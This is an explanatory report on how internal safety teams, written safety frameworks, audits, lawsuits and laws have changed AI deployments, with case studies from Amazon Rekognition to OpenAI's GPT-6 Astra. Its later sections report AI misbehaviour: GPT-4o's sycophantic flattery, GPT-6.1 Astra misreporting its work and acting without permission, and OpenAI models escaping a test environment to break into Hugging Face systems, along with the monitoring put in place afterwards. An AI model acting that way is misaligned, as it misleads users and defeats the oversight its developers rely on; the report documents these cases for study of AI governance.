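# Limiting harm from deployed AI through inside reform and legislation

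## What are the levers, and how can anyone tell that one of them worked?

AI systems such as chatbots, image generators and facial recognition software reach large numbers of people, and some do harm. A chatbot may encourage someone in distress to hurt themselves, and a false face match may lead to an innocent person being jailed. Staff inside the companies try to limit this kind of harm by fixing a product or holding it back, while regulators, courts and legislatures try to force companies to act. Supporters of inside reform point out that employees see problems first and can act within days, long before a legislature can draft a bill. Supporters of legislation answer that an executive can overrule those employees once the product is valuable enough. Both sides can cite cases, and both tend to claim credit whenever a company changed course after they began pushing, but it is harder to establish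 that the pushing caused the change.

### The levers

A lever is any means of pressure that can change what an AI company releases or keeps on the market. The eight most important levers differ mainly in who can use them and what happens to a company that resists.

The lever closest to the product is the internal safety team, whose job is to find and reduce the harms of its own company's systems. The team tests models, writes up the results and recommends fixes. Some companies also run a release gate, a review that a model or feature must pass before launch. The reviewers' only sanction is to withhold approval, and their authority depends on senior management, which can override them or dissolve the team.

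Written release rules are an attempt to set the conditions for releasing a model before commercial pressure arrives. Several developers of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) publish a safety framework, which sets capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer then reports its tests, the risks and the safeguards in a system card. Management controls this lever because it writes the rules and can change them. Unless a law refers to the framework, a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment.

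The wider workforce can protest in ways that range from petitions to resignations. Google staff used several of these in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Protest puts pressure on a company because skilled employees may leave and others may decline to join.

Insider disclosure needs only one current or former employee to take documents or testimony to a journalist, a regulator or a court. It does not penalize the company directly, but works by prompting other people to act. The discloser often loses their job as a result.

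A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes openly to a government or the public without being legally required to. The company also controls this lever. If it breaks the promise, critics can shame it, and a consumer-protection agency can sometimes treat the breach as deception.

A regulator can issue a binding order to change, suspend or stop a service, backed by fines or court action. In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

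People harmed by an AI system can use lawsuits as a lever if the law gives them a private right of action, meaning a right to sue without waiting for a regulator, as Illinois's biometric privacy law does. Courts can award damages or order a company to stop. But suing can take a lot of time and money. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Idaho in which lawyers for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home-care budgets. The wrong party may also end up paying. When a similar algorithm was brought down in Arkansas, the state paid the whole $460,000 settlement and the outside developer paid nothing.

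Legislatures can pass laws written for AI, which can include fines, outright bans or new rights to sue. Johnson and colleagues found that explicit bans took far less time than applying older laws to an algorithm in court. Every ban relevant to their cases covered the use of a technology but not its development.

### Grading an effect

A lever works through a deployment decision, which is a company's choice to release, restrict, alter, delay or withdraw an AI product. The effect falls into one of five grades: *stopped* if the company cancelled the launch or withdrew the product; *delayed* if it launched the product later than planned; *changed* if it added safeguards, left out features or narrowed the permitted uses; *disclosed only* if it published something about a risk but altered nothing; and *no effect* otherwise.

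These grades describe what a company did with a product, but they do not measure harm. A company may withdraw a tool that hardly anyone used, or fix the flaw that critics measured and leave a worse one in place. Even withdrawing a product completely may not help the people it has already harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation abandoned an algorithm after putting it to use, nobody reviewed the decisions it had already produced, so rejected job applicants, for example, were not reconsidered.

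Harm can also be displaced, meaning that the harmful use shifts to another product, company or country instead of ending. For example, Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol, a vendor of predictive policing software, but public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of others. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired its intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as "abandoned" because at least one customer abandoned it. That rule is reasonable for a study of campaigns, but the label does not measure harm.

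### Four tests of cause

Suppose that a company did change a product. Four kinds of evidence bear on why.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get and to overrate. Oregon's human services department worked on a pilot of a child-welfare screening algorithm for four years, then halted the algorithm two weeks after an Associated Press investigation. A gap this short makes coincidence unlikely. But US Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department right after the story appeared, so the dates alone aren't enough to separate the journalists' influence from his.

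Comparing similar cases gives stronger evidence. If a similar company, product or country did not face the pressure but changed anyway, the pressure probably explains little. If it did not change, the case for the lever is much stronger. Good matches are hard to find because companies in the same industry read the same news and fear the same laws.

A company's stated reason for a change is some evidence of what caused it, but executives like to present concessions as matters of principle, and many give no reason. Few of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied explained themselves publicly. Internal documents are better evidence because they were not written for the public, but they tend to become available only through litigation or leaks.

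Another test is whether the restriction lapsed when the pressure did. If a rule disappears once the protests end, the protests probably caused it. A rule that lasts is weaker evidence that they didn't, because the pressure may have changed the company's mind, the threat of a law may have remained, or the business may have been too small to be worth reopening.

All four tests depend on known cases, and those are a skewed sample. If a safety team stops a launch in a meeting, it doesn't make the news, but an objection that managers overruled may well come out later, once somebody gets hurt. The public record therefore probably makes inside reform look weaker than it is, by an amount nobody can estimate from outside. Johnson and colleagues used public material to study 40 campaigns, chosen partly because they were well enough documented, and organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems. These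 figures don't establish a 60 per cent success rate. In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to abandon the system without being legally required to, usually after it was already in use, and the researchers suspect that unreported motives such as shareholder pressure and financial forecasts played a part.

### Facial recognition: what an audit changed

Facial recognition is an unusually good case for trying out these tests, because one of the early studies came with a comparison group. *Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named the companies whose products it tested: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, maker of Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the products on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits they had assembled to represent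 both sexes and a range of skin tones. The products misclassified about 1 per cent of white men and up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined the effect of naming the companies. It reran the benchmark in August 2018 on the three companies' current products and on those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50 per cent, with overall error rates of 8.66 and 6.60 per cent.

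Including Amazon and Kairos in the study makes it much harder to attribute all of the three products' improvement to better training data and routine updates. Both firms sold the same kind of product in the same market, yet their error rates on darker-skinned women were not far from the worst in the first audit. Without them, the study would have shown only that three products improved while image recognition was improving everywhere.

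The comparison does not settle whether being named caused the improvement, because it covers only two companies and nobody had tested either of them in the first round. Their software might have been even worse in 2017 and improved just as fast. Amazon's later record is stronger evidence. Its software lagged until Raji and Buolamwini's paper named the company. Amazon then released an updated version, and by the time of a further audit, *Saving Face* (2020), gender classification was the task on which its product showed its smallest gaps between groups. That sequence is better evidence of cause than exists for most levers, and it followed an audit with no legal force.

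The grade is *changed*, but that does not show that harm fell. *Saving Face* found that Microsoft's smallest gaps were also in gender classification, and inferred that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks on which auditors have publicly tested them. Gender classification is also a different task from matching a suspect's face against a database, which is what worries civil-liberties groups. And a more accurate matcher does not address objections to the surveillance itself.

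### The halts of June 2020

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition, its image-analysis service, to police. According to Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties website, about 70 organisations, hundreds of thousands of petitioners and a number of shareholders asked the company to stop that year, and Amazon employees then publicly demanded the same of Jeff Bezos, the chief executive. Amazon kept selling it. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the United States. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition on 10 June, and Microsoft ruled out selling facial recognition to US police the next day.

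The three announcements differed in grade more than the headlines suggested. IBM's comes closest to *stopped*, although ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* relays an Axios report that the company would keep supporting existing clients. Amazon kept Rekognition on the market but barred one class of customer from one use, so its product *changed*. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was not supplying the software to any US police department at the time. Microsoft's announcement therefore gave up only possible future sales and had *no effect* on any police force then using the technology.

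The timing strongly suggests that the protests triggered Amazon's halt. Two years of petitions had not produced one, and CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* notes that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon's cloud business, had defended police use that February. The company reversed its position sixteen days after Floyd's death. But it also faced pressure from shareholders in the same fortnight, with a vote on 27 May on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance. The campaign group Access Now, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, credited years of work by civil society and investors, and Nicole Ozer of the ACLU (2020) said of the halt that "it took two years."

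Comparing Amazon with other companies points the same way but doesn't settle much. Three companies with quite different stakes in the police market acted within four days of one another, which suggests they were responding to a common shock more than to anything particular to Amazon's workforce. All the large technology companies were exposed to the protests, so none can serve as a control. The closest substitute is the specialist vendors, which had no well-known brand to protect. The Independent noted in 2021 that most police departments bought from such lesser-known firms. These vendors may have kept selling because public anger didn't reach them, or because they had more to lose, since they depend on police contracts far more than Amazon does.

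The companies' stated reasons are of limited help in identifying why they acted. IBM's letter, quoted in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020), condemned the use of the technology for those purposes. Microsoft said it would wait for a national law grounded in human rights. In two short paragraphs, Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* expressed hope that a year would give Congress time to legislate, and mentioned neither the protests nor the staff. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that the company did not explain why it was acting then. Amazon revealed more in its 2022 proxy statement, which told shareholders that in early 2020, before the moratorium, it had consulted police customers and others and rewritten its legal terms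 to require disclosures from law-enforcement users. Amazon presumably expected to keep its police customers when it rewrote those terms. If so, the moratorium broke with a plan already under way, which is further evidence that the protests were the immediate cause.

Amazon's restriction persisted after the street protests ended. The company extended it indefinitely in May 2021, again without explanation. But the restriction was narrower than it had first seemed. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found, from archived copies of the service terms, that a limit to "criminal investigations" was first included on 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. Amazon later said the moratorium covers only the face-comparison feature, and only when police use it in such investigations. The moratorium was voluntary, and Amazon itself decided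 what it covered.

That became important in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting a project with the software. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the bureau could use the facial recognition functions. Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure showed no breach. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported that a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition's services to UK police. Amazon disputes this. Investors have kept pressing Amazon, with little success. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026), Amazon moved in February 2026 to keep a shareholder proposal off the ballot. The proposal sought a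 report on whether Amazon's AI and cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security and Israel's military fit its responsible-AI policies.

The most defensible reading is that the protests set off the halts and that the earlier campaign had made clear what a concession should look like. The staff petition was part of that campaign, and on its own it had not stopped the sales in two years. Nothing in the record separates its contribution from that of the ACLU, the investors or the auditors.

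As for harm, police who wanted facial recognition could still buy it from other companies, and most already did. In 2026 the ACLU filed two more suits over wrongful arrests after false matches, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The federal rules that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for were still under debate that autumn. On 25 September five Democratic members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress before using biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Local government has moved faster, though against different users. In May 2026 Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using facial recognition after a disclosure involving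 the supermarket chain Wegmans. Maung (2026), in *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*, ranks the law among the most restrictive in the country.

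## When have internal safety teams changed or stopped a launch?

Most of the people who pressed Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police had no part in building or testing it. An internal safety team does, and it can raise a problem before the product is released. How much effect its objection has depends on how the company approves releases. In May 2025, OpenAI described its own approval process in unusual detail, after releasing a ChatGPT update that had bothered some of its testers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

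### How a release gate works

OpenAI revises the model behind ChatGPT several times between major versions. Engineers have the model answer prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine many signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This training produces a candidate for release, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company then reviewed such candidates.

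Engineers began with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions that involve no live users. These tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Experienced model designers also spent hours talking with the candidate model to judge whether it seemed helpful and respectful, which staff called a "vibe check".

At OpenAI, safety evaluations were the part of the launch process that could block a release by rule. They mostly tested for harm a malicious user might do with the model, but also covered its answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. For potential frontier models, it also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put them through red-teaming, in which employees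 and outside specialists look for ways to make a model misbehave.

The last test was a small A/B test, in which some users got the candidate model and the rest kept the old one. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" then decided to launch, without identifying a person or committee. The designers who did the vibe check could only advise against launching.

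### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the user trial, people clearly preferred the answers of a version that staff came to call HH, and they were more likely to come back to it daily.

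Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and too extravagant in its praise of users. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled people who had identified the problem, which is worse than overruling people who were only vaguely uneasy.

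OpenAI's managers had to weigh favourable numbers against a judgement of taste. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had also become an important measure for the product team.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the update on, and it later concluded that these had probably made the model more agreeable. The trial also measured approval, so a model trained to win approval should do well on it whether or not its answers are good for users.

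OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the model, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day.

The update therefore counts as *stopped*, but the tone team's objection had *no effect* on the launch. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the update within a weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI went back to a March version, GG, which was also too sycophantic, because reverting further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG stayed in use for months. The reporters uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though they did not tie each case to a version. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default.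 Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

OpenAI called the launch a mistake and changed its rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks.

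### Did the new rule hold?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. The company then gave its safety staff new tests to run in the standard review before launch, covering signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot.

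OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August version. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would keep investigating. This is weak evidence that the company ignored its rule, since new models rarely improve on everything and a ban on every small regression would probably stop most releases. But it does suggest that the rule left managers a good deal of discretion.

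OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 is harder to excuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes tests in which simulated users press the model over a long, deliberately difficult conversation, and the score is the share of the model's messages that break no safety policy. On self-harm, Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the model it replaced, so the share of violating messages tripled from about 3 to about 10 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that the drop in score was statistically significant, but went ahead because live trials had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

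That resembles the reasoning of April 2025, with the real improvement that the live trial now measured harmful answers instead of popularity. But OpenAI had cautioned when it released GPT-5.1 that such measurements have wide error bars, because harmful answers are rare and the trials are small. A trial that detects no increase therefore offers little reassurance. The table of results also has no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell how low the self-harm score would have had to fall before the company held the model back.

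The clearest sign of the rule being applied came on 28 September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) gives the reasons, which came at least partly from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done for a user. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Deception was one of the faults that OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat as a reason to block a launch.

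OpenAI stopped this model but lost little by doing so. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale on 3 September. AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, presented new agents called Dots, which ran on the existing model, the day after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor and includes a test for deception, followed on 17 November, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for an upgrade.

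It is also uncertain whether the 2025 promise was the cause. That July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company afterwards required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents. These tests check whether a model stays within its instructions and authority. OpenAI had also delayed Astra itself under a written cybersecurity threshold. Even without a rule about personality and deception, managers would have worried that autumn about a model that exceeded its authority.

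### Adult mode

OpenAI's other well-documented internal dispute concerned a feature the chief executive wanted. In 2020 its safety and policy staff had argued over Replika, an app that offered chatbot companions, some sexual, built on OpenAI's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the underlying model by asking it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Others at the company argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

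In October 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would reverse that policy and let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. It came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being. The council's role was to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy use, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

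OpenAI briefed the council on the feature in January 2026. All eight members opposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to gain access to the feature. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said the company risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to proceed.

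Employees raised similar concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. They could also point to errors in the software OpenAI planned to use to estimate users' ages, which at one stage classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so the software could have let in some 12 million of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the error rate as roughly 10 per cent, which could still have let in about 10 million.

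During the same period OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed adult mode. According to the Journal's report, as summarized by Landymore in Futurism, the company said that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". The public evidence does not show which account is right. Colleagues who shared her view may still have taken the dismissal as a warning.

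OpenAI delayed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, but insisted that the feature was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had discussed scrapping it. OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment.

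The council's unanimous objection probably wasn't what stopped the feature, since OpenAI kept working on it for about two months afterward. By March, the company had run into several other problems. Engineers found that when they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for what the Financial Times's sources called a "relatively small upside". Families were suing over users' suicides, and OpenAI had just listed those lawsuits among the main risks to its business.

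OpenAI was also turning towards business customers. In the week it shelved adult mode, it closed Sora, its video-generation app, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. It dropped Sora without a similar revolt by its well-being advisers, which suggests that adult mode might have lost its funding anyway. Commercial doubts probably decided the matter, and the safety objections made those doubts more serious because they included details of what could go wrong and, in the case of age prediction, how often.

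The hold has lasted since then. In August 2026 OpenAI was still running an extra filter to keep graphic erotic content from users. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that the feature still had no launch date. The closest grade is *stopped*, although OpenAI has never ruled the feature out. As for displacement, The Next Web points out that smaller companies under less scrutiny already sell AI-generated adult material, so people who wanted an erotic chatbot could get one elsewhere.

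### Two earlier cases: Google's LaMDA and Microsoft's emotion recognition

Google presented LaMDA, a fluent conversational model, in May 2021, well before ChatGPT came out, but did not offer it to the general public as a product. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had repeatedly turned down requests from two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, to release it more widely. At least once, the executives said the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot that made things up could have damaged trust in its search engine, and one that worked well could have taken traffic from search advertising.

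Google opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, to users in the United States and Britain less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the review group, removed the recommendation against launching from their document. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard should launch, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected the document and had also added risks to it.

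Google delayed LaMDA's release by a year or more but did not stop it. While Google held back, some of the risk moved to another company. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose companion chatbots became popular with teenagers and later drew lawsuits over young users' deaths.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of Azure Face, a service customers were already using. The features were meant to infer a person's emotions, gender, age and similar attributes from an image. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, announced the withdrawal together with a new version of its internal standard for AI. She said that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, that inferences from faces might not hold across regions and groups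 of people, and that the technology raised privacy concerns.

Microsoft's withdrawal also counts as *stopped*, at least for general customers, since the company kept the technology for uses such as an app for blind people. Outsiders deserve part of the credit, because psychologists had been attacking the science for years and the European Union was drafting its AI law. But no law yet required the withdrawal, and Microsoft was not facing a scandal over the feature. Amazon, its main competitor in cloud computing, continued to offer emotion labels in Rekognition despite the same outside criticism, which is some evidence that Microsoft's internal review mattered. It also meant that customers who wanted emotion labels could switch to Amazon.

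### Dissolved teams and departures

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that product work had taken priority over safety. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded a group that advised on the company's readiness for highly capable AI, and in early 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

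The three closed groups did research or gave strategic advice and did not run the release approval process, so their closure does not prove, as is often claimed, that nobody was left to object to a launch. Losing them may well have made OpenAI less able to foresee later dangers, but the staff who tested the next ChatGPT update stayed in place. The change to the Model Behavior team, whose members had doubted HH, is more relevant to launches. In September 2025 OpenAI merged this team of about 14 people into the larger group that trains its models. The merger put its members closer to the people who could fix a fault, and under the same managers.

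Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's technology into its products. It kept the Office of Responsible AI and the company-wide rules that office sets, but product designers lost colleagues who had helped them apply those rules.

Several senior safety staff left OpenAI at about the same time in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who had been there less than a year; Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) places most of these exits in a wider reshuffle before the company's planned stock-market listing, which also included commercial executives. It reports a view that the company was clearing out underperformers, but it is unclear whether that view extended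 to the safety staff.

About six weeks later, with Jain now in charge of safety systems, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This suggests that a safety team can still stop a model after losing its leader, if the leader's job carries enough authority. The departures may also have helped, because safety researchers are hard to replace, which gives their objections some weight even when no rule does. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that August.

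### What gives a team influence

Critics of inside reform suspect that safety teams exist mainly to protect a company's reputation. OpenAI's handling of adult mode supports that suspicion. The company introduced a well-being council and announced an erotic chatbot on the same day, then told the council it would go ahead whatever the members thought. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only partly counters the suspicion, because the company explained it in a newspaper interview while preparing to sell shares, when a reputation for caution is useful.

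Google did not publicize its refusals to release LaMDA, and they became widely known only after they had begun to look like a commercial mistake. A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to hold back a valuable product in private. Microsoft gave up features that customers were using. A safety team can serve a company's image and still change its products, and managers who have boasted about a team may find it awkward to ignore its advice.

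Formal authority helps most when managers are under pressure to launch. In April 2025 OpenAI's designers had to persuade managers to give up an update that users liked. If failing a sycophancy test had been enough to block the launch, the managers would have had to justify an exception. Even so, someone senior can usually grant the exception or redefine the reviewers' job, as Gennai did when she treated Bard as an experiment. A veto therefore depends on an executive's support. Crampton had that support at Microsoft, but the staff who opposed adult mode were arguing against a promise that Altman had already made in public.

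Safety teams can argue more firmly from measurements than from taste. An investor or a lawyer can act on "about 12 per cent of minors pass as adults", but not on "it feels off". Still, measuring a problem doesn't always stop a launch. OpenAI measured and published a decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm scores, then released the model, since it had set no public minimum score. Measurements restrain a company far more if it sets the pass mark before it knows the results.

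The cost of delay probably explains more of these outcomes than any other factor. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had a strong model on sale, and it could shelve adult mode because investors expected little from it. Google's case is the closest to a controlled comparison. Its executives held LaMDA back on safety grounds while no competitor had a popular chatbot. Once ChatGPT was gaining millions of users, Google launched a product built on LaMDA over its own reviewers' objections.

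## Do a company's own written safety thresholds hold back a model?

OpenAI set no public pass mark for self-harm before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. It and its competitors do publish rules in advance for a few larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

### How a safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of written safety thresholds in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and most of them follow similar steps.

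A company first names a dangerous capability and describes how it could lead to severe harm. It then sets a threshold for that capability, usually in words and only occasionally as a test score. Staff test each new model and try hard to bring out its full abilities, since a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

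OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model counts as High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, because it could do damage before release.

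A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

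The frameworks differ most in what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development.

### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI cut back its research. It stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some of Astra's training stopped too, although Astra had no part in the break-in.

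On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

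On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other jobs involving Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). It was the first model to get that rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said in the same announcement that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. It began releasing the model in stages on 3 September, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

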